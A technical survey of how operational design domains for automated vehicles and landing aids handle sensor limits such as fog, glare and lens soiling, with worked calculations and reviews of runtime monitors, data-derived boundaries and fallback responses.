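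| Margin | 50 metres, so the vehicle treats a reading below 150 metres as the boundary |

The visibility threshold depends on the car's speed. At just over 70 km/h, the car needs a detection range of 60 metres. If tests show that the network reliably detects a pedestrian as long as the fog leaves at least 17% of her contrast, its detection range is about 60% of the visibility, according to the standard fog model. A range of 60 metres therefore requires a visibility of 100 metres. At 120 km/h, the car would need about 145 metres of range and about 240 metres of visibility, so a single fog limit for all speeds would be either unsafe on the motorway or needlessly strict in town.

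The margin covers errors in the measurement. If the vehicle's estimate can be 25% too high, a reading of 150 metres might mean a true average of 120 metres. The average also lags 2.5 seconds behind the actual visibility when fog thickens steadily. The remaining 20 metres of margin cover this lag if visibility falls by no more than 8 metres per second.

The drop in visibility at a fog bank can exceed this margin. If visibility falls from 300 to 80 metres over 50 metres of road, a car at 72 km/h loses 88 metres of visibility per second. A larger margin would stop the car on many mornings when it could drive safely, and still not cover this case. The maker would do better to exclude stretches of road known for fog banks, or to lower the speed there. A roadside visibility meter would give an earlier warning and wouldn't depend on the car's sensors, but it measures only the fog around the meter.

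ISO also lets writers add a duration, and gives the example of an ODD that permits up to two minutes of heavy rain. This is risky for sensor limits, because heavy rain reduces detection range as soon as it starts, and a vehicle at 70 km/h travels 2.3 kilometres in two minutes. A time allowance makes more sense for effects that build up gradually, such as water collecting on the road.

Engineers can test the finished condition in a fog chamber. They set the visibility to 100 metres, as measured by a reference instrument, count the missed detections at 60 metres, and compare the vehicle's visibility estimate with the instrument's reading. ISO also calls for tests across and outside the boundary of the operational design domain, including attempts to switch the system on where it should not activate.

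### Conditions that are acceptable only separately

An ODD that permits driving at night and in rain also permits driving on a rainy night, unless it excludes the combination. The simulated camera above has a range of 205 metres by day and 135 at night. Suppose rain alone reduces the daytime range by 30%, to 143 metres. With 5 m/s² of braking, either condition alone allows at least 115 km/h. If the two reductions multiply, the range on a rainy night is about 94 metres, which allows only 94 km/h. An ODD that permits night and rain separately, with a single speed limit of 110 km/h, would therefore be unsafe on a rainy night.

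The reductions from rain and darkness may not simply multiply. At night, headlights light up raindrops near the car, so rain can impair a camera more than it does by day. The maker has to test the two conditions together because it can't calculate their combined effect from separate results.

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the taxonomy, which lists the parameters and their ranges, from the ontology, which describes the relations between parameters. Experts can often state the ranges easily, but the relations are much harder to define in advance, especially where weather is involved. Some researchers therefore split an ODD into small parts, called micro-ODDs, and handle each separately, so that a rainy night can have its own speed limit. But ten attributes with three levels each give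 59,049 combinations, so the maker has to group those that affect the sensors in the same way.

### Glare

Glare is harder to specify than fog because no single external quantity determines it. It depends on the sun's position, dirt on the windscreen and the camera's exposure. *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, from the University of York, notes that cameras may work poorly in bright sunlight at oblique angles and gives this as a reason to include lighting details in the ODD.

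One solution is for the ODD to exclude driving within 20° of the sun's direction when the sun is less than 10° above the horizon and not covered by clouds. The car can calculate the angles from its position, heading and clock, and an operator can calculate them a year ahead. At 50° north in late March, the sun takes about an hour to sink the last 10°, so the feature couldn't be used to drive due west for that hour on clear evenings.

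The geometric rule is too strict in some conditions and too loose in others. It stops a car with a clean windscreen on a hazy evening even though the camera works well. It also allows a car with a greasy windscreen to head 30° away from the sun, where scattered light may still hide a pedestrian. The rule also leaves out the camera's exposure.

A limit on the contrast between objects and road in the camera image covers all these causes. However, an operator can't use it to predict whether a route will be open at six in the evening, and the system can only estimate the contrast of a pedestrian it hasn't detected. It makes sense to put the angles in the ODD, for planning, and to make the image contrast a condition on the camera's input. Keeping the windscreen clean then becomes a maintenance requirement.

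### Whether the sensor's own state belongs in the ODD

A lens covered in mud affects detection as much as fog does, but it is a temporary condition of a single car. The standards mostly keep such conditions out of the ODD. Khastgir requires the system to monitor itself as well as the ODD attributes, which implies that the system's own condition is separate from the ODD. ISO 34503 covers conditions inside the vehicle in an informative annex, under the broader term "operational design conditions".

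This separation lets a road authority compare a maker's ODD with its roads and weather, which it couldn't do if the boundary depended on how clean each car's sensors were. But an ODD that describes only the outside world implicitly assumes that the sensors are clean and working. The camera and lidar in the simulation reach 193 metres at night, which is enough for 130 km/h. If dirt disables the lidar, the range falls to 135 metres, which is too short for that speed even though the road and weather are the same.

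DGITM keeps both kinds of information by attaching each ODD to a system in a particular state, so the intact system has one ODD and a degraded system has another. In the example, the intact car may drive at 130 km/h at night, but the car without a working lidar may not. Both ODDs still describe only external conditions, and the sensors' state determines which one applies.

This seems the best available solution, but it multiplies the testing. Five sensors that can each be clean, dirty or off give 243 states. The maker can group these into a few according to the remaining detection range. The maker still has to show that the car can detect which state it is in.

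### The ODD as wherever the system works

A maker could avoid these difficulties by defining the ODD as all the conditions in which the system is safe. DGITM finds this approach consistent with designing a system for certain conditions. Taken to its conclusion, this approach would make the ODD the set of all hazards that the system can handle without unacceptable harm.

DGITM raises several objections. The maker would have to analyse every scenario in detail before it could state an ODD. Descriptors would be hard to standardise, because one system may recognise a pedestrian mainly by speed and another by size. The ODD would also reveal exactly what the sensors can detect, which makers treat as a trade secret. Drivers also can't be expected to know which hazards the system handles, so requests to take over would seem unpredictable.

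A more basic problem is that such an ODD can never be wrong. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian in fog, the fog was outside the ODD by definition. The maker has therefore promised nothing, and nobody can test the boundary.

DGITM therefore leaves hazards and the system's responses out of the ODD, but includes fixed road features and visibility. It calls visibility a borderline case because visibility affects which hazards the system can detect. The test is whether someone without access to the car's software could work out if the car was inside its ODD at a given moment. The fog condition above passes because it sets a true visibility of 100 metres, which an independent instrument can check. If it gave only the reading of 150 metres, the answer would depend on the car's own estimate.

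### A separate domain for the learned component

According to Christensen and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies the idea of an ODD to any AI-based system and, by extension, to each learned component inside it. The system's domain describes the world outside the aircraft, while a component's domain can describe the data that reach the network.

A landing aid with a forward camera shows how the two connect. Suppose the system has to recognise runways 45 metres wide from up to 6 kilometres away, in daylight. The camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels, so at 6 kilometres the runway is 15 pixels wide:

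2,000 × 45 / 6,000 = 15

If the developers trained and tested the network on runways at least 20 pixels wide, its domain extends only to 4.5 kilometres from the runway. Between 4.5 and 6 kilometres, the aircraft is inside the system's domain but outside the network's. The developers can shorten the system's range, fit a longer lens, retrain the network, or have another instrument cover the gap. They would have overlooked the gap if they had written only the system's domain.

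The general requirement is that every condition in the system's domain produces an input inside the component's domain, unless another part of the system covers the exception. In road vehicles too, limits on camera contrast, the share of saturated pixels and the number of lidar points therefore fit naturally in the component's domain. A dirty windscreen can then push the network out of its domain while the car stays inside its ODD. Limits based on what the network can do also cause fewer problems in the component's domain, because the developer can test them against recorded inputs and the public boundary doesn't depend on them.

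Rabe, in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, counts 72 objectives in EASA's publications for approving systems that use machine learning. Christensen and colleagues work from an EASA concept paper, which is non-binding guidance. Its topics include learning assurance (evidence that developers trained a model properly) and continuous safety assessment. Rabe argues that neither of the road standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 explicitly supports the management of training data.

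### Drawing the boundary from data

If experts can't state how all the conditions interact, developers can try to derive the boundary from recordings. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, treat each recorded set of conditions as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. They centre a bell-shaped function on every point. At a distance of d widths from sample i, its value is

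αᵢ = exp(−d² / 2)

and the values from all N samples combine into a single score:

α = 1 − (1 − α₁) × (1 − α₂) × … × (1 − α_N)

A new condition one width away from a single sample scores 0.61, and one that is one width away from each of two samples scores 0.85. Conditions that score above a threshold are inside the domain. The typical gap between neighbouring samples determines the width of each sample's function, and isolated samples get narrower functions so that one odd recording adds little to the domain.

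The researchers use held-out samples to set the threshold so that at most a stated share of these samples, such as 10%, falls outside the domain. If they also have samples known to be outside the domain, they shrink the functions that contribute most at those points until the score there falls below a chosen maximum.

The researchers tested the method on data for ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system that is still in development. The vertical part had 622,110 samples and the horizontal part 385,925. The intended domain was already known for both parts, so the researchers could compare it with the derived one at a million test points. More than 99% of the points that the method accepted belonged to the known domain, compared with 79% of all test points for the vertical part and 74% for the horizontal.

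With a budget of 10%, however, the derived boundary included only 59% of the test points in the known vertical domain and 46% of those in the horizontal one. The method left out large parts of the domain because the recordings didn't cover them. These percentages are shares of artificial test points, half of which were spread evenly over the parameter ranges, so they don't measure how much of its flying time an aircraft would spend inside the boundary.

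The main alternative, a convex hull, is the tightest boundary around the samples that has no dents or holes. If a car has recorded high speeds in dry weather and low speeds in heavy rain, the hull also includes medium speeds in medium rain, which the car may never have recorded. In a test with a region cut out of the vertical domain, the hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of the points in that region. The kernel method accepted 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% after the researchers added samples from the region as known exclusions.

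These results support using the method to describe where data exist, but they don't show that the system is safe there, as Christensen and colleagues acknowledge. Unsafe conditions that appear in the recordings stay inside the boundary unless someone labels them. This is a serious weakness for perception, because many errors go unnoticed. A fleet might record thousands of drives into a low sun without a pedestrian ever stepping into the road, and the method would place low sun well inside the domain.

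The 10% budget limits how often the method rejects a condition that belongs inside the domain, but not how often it accepts one that doesn't. The limit holds only if future conditions resemble the held-back samples. The researchers haven't tested the method when conditions change between development and use, or when some labels are wrong.

Adding parameters makes the boundary less certain. In a test with five parameters and few samples, Christensen and colleagues compared the derived domain with the true one at a fixed threshold. The overlap (shared volume divided by combined volume) was at most 0.029 with the default rule for the widths and reached 0.591 with narrower widths. An ODD for a road vehicle usually has more than five attributes. The researchers present their method as support for experts, and for sensor limits it makes most sense for finding gaps in an existing ODD.

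### Tracing training data to the ODD

A maker can defend an ODD limit only if its training and test data cover the conditions within that limit. Rabe proposes a process for checking this from the ODD to the data and back. Developers describe the ODD in ordinary language and break it down into dimensions such as road type, weather and light. They use these to define scenarios, each with the vehicle, the surrounding traffic and the environment, and remove those that make no sense. They then assign every recording to the scenarios it represents, delete recordings they don't need, and collect any that are missing.

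This assignment makes it possible to check that every scenario has some data, that each has enough, and that the distribution represents the ODD without bias. The total size of a dataset is little help with these checks. For example, three levels each of light, rain and visibility on two types of road give 54 combinations. If 90% of 100,000 images come from clear, dry days, the other 52 combinations share 10,000 images, which is fewer than 200 each on average, and some probably have none.

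Engineers can also trace from the data to the ODD conditions that depend on them, which is useful when the data turn out to be wrong. If they discover that the lidar on one recording car was misaligned, they can look up which conditions depended on that car's labels. If the car supplied nearly all the data for foggy nights, the ODD should exclude foggy nights until engineers have replaced those data.

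Deleting data from outside the ODD removes examples that the network needs for training and testing, a problem Rabe doesn't discuss. A Level 3 car that enters thick fog still has to perceive the road for several seconds while the driver takes over, and a Level 4 car has to find a place to stop. The claim that the process can shrink a dataset substantially without harming performance is also untested. Rabe lists experiments on KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes among the next steps.

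Tracing also requires every recording to carry the right information. Many datasets label an image "foggy" without giving the visibility, so the image can't support a threshold of 100 metres. Having a general model label the images afterwards might help. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested four vision-language models, which process images and text together, on 232 road and weather concepts partly taken from ISO 34503, without special training for the task. The models did best when the task was divided among prompts for different specialities, such as signs or weather, and the prompts included definitions and reasoning steps.

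This evidence is thin for sensor limits. Only 12 of the 232 concepts concern weather, each concept has ten images, and most images show daytime scenes. Each image has only one label, so the classification test measures how often a model finds the labelled concept but not how often it reports something that isn't there. The weather prompt sorts rain into light, moderate and heavy by its appearance, so checking a limit of 2.5 millimetres per hour still requires a rain gauge at the time of recording.

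## Detecting during operation that a limit has been reached

A vehicle can stay within its ODD only if it detects when it has reached the boundary. Run-time monitors do this by checking whether the sensors, the inputs or the outputs are still reliable, and they differ mainly in which of these they check.

| What the monitor watches | Typical signals | A failure it catches | A failure it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
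| The sensor | Saturated pixels, blocked areas of the lens | Mud on the lens | A turned camera with sharp images |
| The surroundings | Visibility, rainfall, light, position | Fog thicker than the ODD permits | A greasy windscreen in fine weather |
| Likeness to training data | Brightness, edges, number of lidar points | Smoke that was absent from the training data | A familiar-looking image that the network gets wrong |
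| The model's uncertainty | Spread of repeated outputs, internal values | A cyclist the network only half recognises | A pedestrian the network misses every time |
| Agreement between sensors | Differences between camera, lidar and radar | Loss of one sensor | An error that all sensors share |

### Watching the sensor

The simplest monitor counts saturated pixels. For each frame, the software divides the number of pixels at the maximum value by the total and raises an alarm if this share stays above a threshold for several frames. A single share for the whole image is too coarse, because with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a pedestrian 50 metres away covers only about 1,400 pixels of a two-megapixel image, or 0.07%. The software therefore has to divide the image into tiles and calculate the share for each one, with the lowest threshold for tiles that show the road ahead.

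Detecting dirt on a lens requires a classifier, because mud, water and ice produce different pixel values. Developers label images from dirty lenses, train a small network on them and run it on the live images. *WoodScape* (2019), a dataset from surround-view cameras, separates opaque soiling such as mud from transparent soiling such as water. These cameras get dirty easily because they have no windscreen in front of them. *TiledSoilingNet* (2020) estimates how much of each image tile the dirt covers, and the system can use such an estimate to start a lens washer. According to *SoilingNet* (2019), the system can also switch off the perception software or lower its confidence. The location of the dirt matters, since perception may still work in the clean parts of the image.

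Monitors with fixed rules are easier to check but cover less. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) describes a monitor for surveillance cameras that detects only the loss of texture when something covers the lens and abrupt changes in brightness. On one public dataset, it detected 66.7% of the events it was designed for and 1.6% of the others. It raised no false alarms in 9.09 hours of footage, but a monitor that averages one every three hours could also raise none in that time.

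Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, proposes a single health score for a camera. A network estimates the severity s, from 0 to 1, of 12 kinds of degradation, including glare, fog, blur and a blocked lens. The score is the product over all 12 of

(1 − s)^w

where the weight w ranges from 0.76 for image compression to 1.84 for a blocked lens. Glare has a weight of 1.65, so an image with a glare severity of 0.3 and no other problem scores 0.56. That is below 0.6, the limit for "critical".

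Multiplying lets one severe problem dominate the score, as Aher intends, but it also accumulates small errors. The 12 weights add up to 15. If the network estimates a severity of 0.01 for every kind of degradation in a clean image, the score is 0.99^15, or 0.86, so the image falls below the limit of 0.9 for "healthy".

On artificially degraded KITTI images, the score had an average error of 0.064. Seven kinds of degradation made the YOLOv8 detector fail. For these, the score fell below 0.8 before the detector failed, with an average lead of 0.47 on the severity scale. This lead can't be converted into seconds, because a splash of mud can take the severity from 0 to 1 between two frames. Such a large lead also means that the monitor often warns while the detector still works. The network was trained only on synthetic degradation, although Aher reports that the method transfers to real fog,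 rain and snow.

### Watching the surroundings

An ODD monitor reads the car's position, clock, rain sensor and light sensor, estimates the conditions it can't read directly, and checks each value against the ODD. Cars usually have no instrument for visibility, but software can estimate it from the camera with the standard fog model. It measures the contrast of the lane markings at a near and a far distance and calculates

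β = ln(near contrast / far contrast) / (far distance − near distance)

If the contrast is 40% at 10 metres and 20% at 33 metres, β is 0.03 per metre, which means a visibility of about 100 metres. Worn markings further ahead could produce the same estimate in clear air. Veiling glare lowers the contrast at both distances by a similar factor, so the estimated visibility stays high even when the glare hides pedestrians.

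A weather service doesn't depend on the car's sensors, and it can warn of fog before the car gets there. But its reports cover a wide area and may be several minutes old, so they won't show a short fog bank or the spray behind a lorry.

Many other ODD conditions, such as worn markings or a damaged road surface, have no dedicated sensor, but vision-language models might be able to detect them. Ünal and colleagues tested such models on 2,320 images and measured recall, the share of images in which a model named the labelled concept. GPT-4o had a recall of 0.40 when given all 232 concepts in a single list. Splitting the list among five specialist prompts raised recall to 0.59, and adding reasoning steps raised it to 0.73. Asking the model to check its first answer lowered recall to 0.36, slightly below the result for the single list. Making it identify the road type before naming concepts lowered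 recall to 0.22, because mistakes in the first step carried over into the second.

The researchers then gave the best prompts to four models. "Triggers" here are properties of the scene, such as signs that are hard to read.

| Recall for | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick | Molmo-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All concepts | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Markings | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
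| Scenery | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Signs | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Triggers | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

The weather results come from only 120 images, so the differences between the top three models there mean little.

In a second test, on street images from the Mapillary Vistas dataset, the models also had to locate each element. Gemini had a recall of 0.977, but only 71% of its detections were correct. GPT-4o had a recall of 0.922, and 82% of its detections were correct. The researchers attribute the higher recall in this test mainly to its broader, more common categories, such as roads and buildings.

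Ünal and colleagues conclude that a recall of 0.73 is too low for an onboard sensor, and they suggest offline uses such as checking a route in advance. The amount of computation also favors offline use, since the best method needs about 24,500 tokens (word fragments) of instructions for each image and submits the image five times. If three conditions matter at once and a model detects each independently with a probability of 0.73, it detects all three only 39% of the time. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

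### Comparing the input with training data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection looks for data unlike the training data, so nobody has to list the bad conditions in advance. A common tool is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. It learns to reconstruct only normal data, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the input is unusual.

Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over*, use an autoencoder to monitor the lidar of a ground robot in smoke-filled tunnels. Their method has five steps:

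1. Calculate 12 features of each scan. These include the number of points, their density and intensity, and the distance between the robot's position according to lidar and its position according to radar.
2. Scale each feature by its average and spread in clear air.
3. Give the last 100 scans to an autoencoder that has learned only from clear air, and calculate the reconstruction error.
4. Average the last 50 errors.
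5. If the average exceeds the 99th percentile of the errors in clear air, estimate the robot's position from radar instead of lidar.

The robot switched to radar in both smoke runs and made no unnecessary switch in the two clear ones. One of the clear runs apparently also supplied the training data, so only the other was an independent check for false alarms. The researchers had no independent measure of the robot's true position in the tunnels, so they could compare the lidar and radar estimates only with each other. Using fewer features improved the results in smoke.

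This monitor would be slow for a road vehicle. At five scans per second, the 100 scans cover 20 seconds, and the average covers 10 seconds of results. A car at 90 km/h travels 250 metres in 10 seconds. A severe loss of data would raise the average sooner.

### Watching the model's uncertainty

A detector's own score is the measure of its uncertainty that takes the least computation, but it is poorly calibrated on degraded images. Monte Carlo dropout takes more. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units, normally only during training. To monitor a detector, the software leaves dropout on, runs the same image perhaps 20 times, matches the boxes from the different runs, and raises an alarm if their scores or positions vary too much. This works for a half-hidden cyclist who appears in 12 of the 20 runs. But if a pedestrian appears in none of them, the runs don't differ and the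 software raises no alarm. Similarly, in the test by Vassilev and colleagues, five detectors all missed the same stop sign.

A detector's uncertainty is easier to interpret together with the ODD conditions. Suppose a detector is wrong in 1% of clear frames and 20% of foggy ones, and its uncertainty is high in 60% of the wrong frames and 5% of the correct ones. High uncertainty then means an 11% chance of error in clear weather and a 75% chance in fog. Even when uncertainty is low, the chance of error in fog is nearly 10%.

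In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) build this kind of calculation into a monitor for automated valet parking. They first list the conditions that each of the car's abilities depends on. Then they trace hazards, such as a collision with a hidden pedestrian, back to their causes and set limits for the conditions involved. For example, their lightest rain class ends at 2.5 millimetres per hour, and their densest fog class covers visibility below 60 metres.

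The causes form a Bayesian network, a graph that assigns each event a probability that depends on the events leading to it. Experts supply the first probabilities, and simulations can refine them. The network also accounts for how much of the training data shows the relevant scenarios. While the car drives, the software enters the current weather, road type and speed, and combines them with the uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout to calculate a confidence in the detector.

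The researchers ran the monitor in the CARLA simulator while changing the weather. They show its confidence values but report no detection rate, false-alarm rate or comparison with dropout alone, so the benefit of the combination is still unproven.

Some of the ODD limits that the paper derives from simulations also look wrong. Under one pair of rules, a car driving faster than 57 km/h in heavy rain is inside the ODD if the fog value is at most 2,615, and outside it if the value is higher. The paper gives fog as visibility in metres, so these rules allow the car to drive in thicker fog but not in thinner fog.

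### Comparing sensors

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes software that compares the outputs of a camera model and a lidar model on a Volkswagen ID.3. The software calculates a safety zone around the car from its speed, steering angle and braking distance, and ignores objects outside the zone. It then compares the class, distance and size of the remaining objects in the two outputs, and raises an alarm if the differences exceed limits taken from the hazard analysis.

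In a car park, the researchers put a box with a poster of a car in the test car's path. The camera model classified the box as a truck, while the lidar model detected a few points but no vehicle. When the box entered the safety zone, the test car made an emergency stop.

A second monitor compares the camera image with the training data. It flagged a person lying on the road and also triggered an emergency stop. After the researchers retrained the perception model on that recording, it recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. Because the model had been trained on that scene, this is weak evidence that it would recognise people lying in other positions. Both tests were demonstrations, and the researchers report no error rates.

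The design requires a majority of the models to confirm each object, but the test car had only two models, so if they disagree, neither has a majority. Possenti and colleagues describe a related problem, that fusion can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it. One method in their review, by Jin and colleagues, avoids the tie by treating the radar as a fault-free reference for the camera and lidar, which works only while the radar is clean. Possenti and colleagues also point out that most diagnostic models learn from data dominated by bad weather, with few examples of hardware or software faults.

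### Three monitors on a landing approach

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests three kinds of monitor on the same task, finding the runway in a camera image during landing. An ODD monitor checks the operating conditions. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor looks for inputs that satisfy the ODD but differ from the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs that the network's output is wrong. The paper classes every method that uses the network's internal values or outputs as out-of-model-scope monitoring, including many that other papers call OOD detection.

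The images come from LARD, a dataset generated largely with Google Earth Studio. The researchers kept only the 64% of its 12,212 training images that satisfied the ODD. They trained a small YOLO detector on 6,410 images of 22 runways and validated it on 1,458 images of five others. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 further runways, including some images outside the ODD.

The ODD monitor used the aircraft's position and attitude, which satellite positioning and inertial sensors would supply in flight. It checked whether the aircraft was inside a cone-shaped approach path, between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and within set angles. The ODD also requires clear daylight, but the monitor couldn't check for it because the dataset has no weather or lighting information.

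The out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor measured four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It rejected an image if any property had a value among the most extreme for the training images, for example the outermost 1%.

To build the out-of-model-scope monitor, the researchers collected the values in the network's last layer for correct detections in the training images. They grouped similar values and drew a box around each group. The monitor rejects a detection whose values lie outside all the boxes.

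The researchers counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway or reported a false one. A runway counted as found only if its true and predicted boxes overlapped by at least 70% of their combined area. The table converts the results to numbers per 1,000 images.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 |
| ODD | 46 | 156 | 159 |
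| OOD | 41 | 161 | 150 |
| Out-of-model-scope | 40 | 162 | 66 |
| ODD and out-of-model-scope | 74 | 127 | 203 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because the gain from combining them is nearly the sum of their separate gains. The three separate gains total 127, and the combination caught 97.

The monitors look less effective when compared with chance. Together they rejected 408 images per 1,000, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 82 errors. The detector was still wrong on 17.7% of the images the monitors accepted, compared with 20.2% without any monitor. The out-of-model-scope monitor was right in 38% of its rejections and the other two in about 22%, hardly more than the 20% expected from random rejection. This measure is somewhat unfair to the ODD monitor, which is supposed to reject images outside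 the ODD even when the detector can handle them.

In a second experiment, the researchers applied five kinds of damage to the test images, at three strengths each. The damage left the position data unchanged, so the ODD monitor couldn't detect it, and they tested only the other two monitors. The table shows five of the 15 cases, with results again given per 1,000 images.

| Damage | Errors without a monitor | OOD: errors caught | OOD: correct results rejected | Out-of-model-scope: errors caught | Out-of-model-scope: correct results rejected |
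|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, strong | 605 | 605 | 395 | 204 | 98 |
| Fog, strong | 293 | 281 | 666 | 80 | 90 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 386 | 60 | 134 | 62 | 108 |
| Noise, light | 319 | 319 | 679 | 39 | 114 |
| Noise, strong | 816 | 816 | 184 | 47 | 85 |

The out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor rejected every image under strong brightness and strong noise, so it caught every error. With light noise it rejected 998 images per 1,000, although the detector was right on 681 of them. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such image damage is rare. In practice, though, the monitor makes the aircraft's operational design domain (ODD) narrower than its designers specified.

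Frosted blur, by contrast, nearly doubled the detector's errors at medium strength, but the OOD monitor rejected only 194 images per 1,000, about the same rate as for undamaged images. The four properties the monitor uses apparently change little under this blur.

The out-of-model-scope monitor caught only 47 of the 816 errors under strong noise. The researchers suggest that damage that disturbs the network also disturbs a monitor that relies on the network's values. Some of the errors may also have been missed runways, which the monitor cannot catch because it checks only the detections that the network outputs. Dario and colleagues conclude that these monitors reject too many correct results for safety-critical systems.

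### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

The results for light noise illustrate a general objection to OOD monitors, that unusual inputs aren't always the ones on which the model fails. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this by brightening small photographs. A classifier was right on 93.7% of the original images, 80.4% at twice the brightness, 55.2% at three times and 37.9% at four times. A monitor that rejects everything at twice the brightness discards about four correct answers for every wrong one. A monitor that accepts all the original images lets through the 6.3% that the classifier gets wrong. On the road, accepting every familiar-looking image is especially dangerous in low sun, when a pedestrian may not be visible in the image.

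Guérin and colleagues recommend judging a monitor by whether it rejects wrong outputs and accepts correct ones. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set monitoring thresholds, uses the same definition. In experiments with six monitors, two types of network and 27 sets of unusual data, Guérin and colleagues found that good results in detecting unusual data can give a false impression of safety and don't identify which monitor is best at detecting errors.

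The objection is right that monitors should be tested against errors, but OOD detection is still worth keeping. Testing against errors requires labelled examples of each kind of failure, and developers have none for conditions that nobody foresaw. An OOD monitor can still respond to those conditions, though it will also reject some images that the model could have handled.

### Monitors that depend on the blinded sensor

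A monitor that gets its data from a blinded sensor may fail too, depending on what it looks for. A saturated patch can hide a pedestrian, but a monitor that counts saturated pixels still works because those pixels read 255. A monitor that has to recognise something in the scene is more vulnerable. If glare hides the lane markings, the software can't use them to estimate visibility, and a vision-language model can't report that they are worn. Even a monitor designed to find blockages may face ambiguous cases. For example, on an unlit road at night, it may be unable to distinguish mud from the black sky.

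A learned monitor can fail when its sensor stops sending data. The autoencoder in the tunnel experiment produces a result only when a new scan arrives, and in one of the smoke runs the scans stopped. Mukherjee and colleagues had added a separate rule for this case, which treats the lidar as unavailable when its latest scan is more than 1.5 seconds old. A car at 90 km/h would travel about 38 metres in that time.

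The best protection is a second source of information that fails for different reasons. For glare, this could be radar or the calculated position of the sun. A monitor developed for dirt and weather may not recognise when someone blinds a sensor on purpose.

### False alarms and thresholds

When degradation is rare, most of the alarms from even an accurate monitor can be false. Suppose the sensors are degraded in one minute out of every 1,000, and the monitor detects 95% of the degraded minutes and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. About 91% of its alarms would then be false.

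| In 100,000 minutes | Minutes | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded | 100 | 95 |
| Not degraded | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,094 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms (about 9%) are correct. Someone who drives for an hour a day would get about four false alarms a week and one correct alarm every two and a half weeks.

A driver who has responded to ten warnings and found nothing wrong may well ignore the next one. The detection rate then overstates how much the monitor protects people. Although the monitor detects 95% of the degraded minutes, fewer than half of them lead to a response if drivers respond to only half of the warnings.

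Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the monitor misses more degraded minutes. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%. If two separate checks made independent errors, requiring an alarm from both would help more. The detection rate would fall to 90% and the false-alarm rate to 0.01%, so about 90% of alarms would be correct. But the same wet road can cause errors in both checks, and waiting for a second alarm takes time.

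The number of false alarms also depends on how often the monitor runs. A camera monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame would raise 18 false alarms a minute at 30 frames per second.

Information about the surroundings can make alarms more reliable without any change to the monitor. If a weather service reports fog in an area, and the sensors there are degraded in one minute out of 20, 83% of the same monitor's alarms are correct. The system could therefore use a lower alarm threshold in reported fog and a higher one in clear weather, but mud on the lens on a clear day would then have to produce a stronger signal to trigger an alarm.

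The right threshold also depends on what the alarm triggers. In the example there are 10.5 false alarms for every correct one, so a response is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 10.5 times as much harm after a correct alarm as it causes after a false one. Washing the lens easily meets this condition. An emergency stop may not, because an unnecessary fallback in dense traffic is itself a hazard, as Ünal and colleagues point out. One monitor can therefore have several thresholds, with a low one for starting the washer and a much higher one for stopping the car.

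## Choosing the response: slow down, hand over or stop

When a monitor detects a limit, or a forecast predicts one, the vehicle can keep driving under tighter restrictions, ask the driver to take over, call a remote operator, or stop. Each response takes time, and the vehicle relies on its remaining sensors until the response is complete.

| Response | What the remaining sensors must do | What else it needs |
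|---|---|---|
| Continue under tighter limits | Detect obstacles within a shorter stopping distance | A reliable estimate of the remaining detection range |
| Hand over to the driver | Keep the car in its lane and clear of traffic until the driver has control | A driver who is receptive and can see the road |
| Call a remote operator | Supply images a person can interpret, and support a stop if the connection fails | A fast, steady connection |
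| Stop on the shoulder | Find a free shoulder and detect traffic in the lanes between | A shoulder within reach |
| Stop in the lane | Follow the lane and detect the vehicle ahead | Drivers behind who notice in time |

*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) calls a system fail-operational if it keeps its full performance after a fault, and fail-degraded if it continues safely with reduced performance. Its example of a fail-degraded system is a combustion engine with a limp-home mode, which lets the driver finish the trip at reduced speed. A car with no fault does much the same when it slows down because its camera's range has dropped.

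### Planned and unplanned exits

The choice of response depends mostly on how early the warning comes. *Implementation aspects of Distributed ODD attribute Value Awareness* (Vreeswijk, Khastgir and colleagues, 2023), a report for the Conference of European Directors of Roads (CEDR), classifies ODD exits by whether the system can predict them and whether their location is fixed.

| | Fixed location | Variable location |
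|---|---|---|
| Planned | A motorway exit on the car's map | Announced roadworks |
| Unplanned | A school zone missing from the map | Sudden dense fog |

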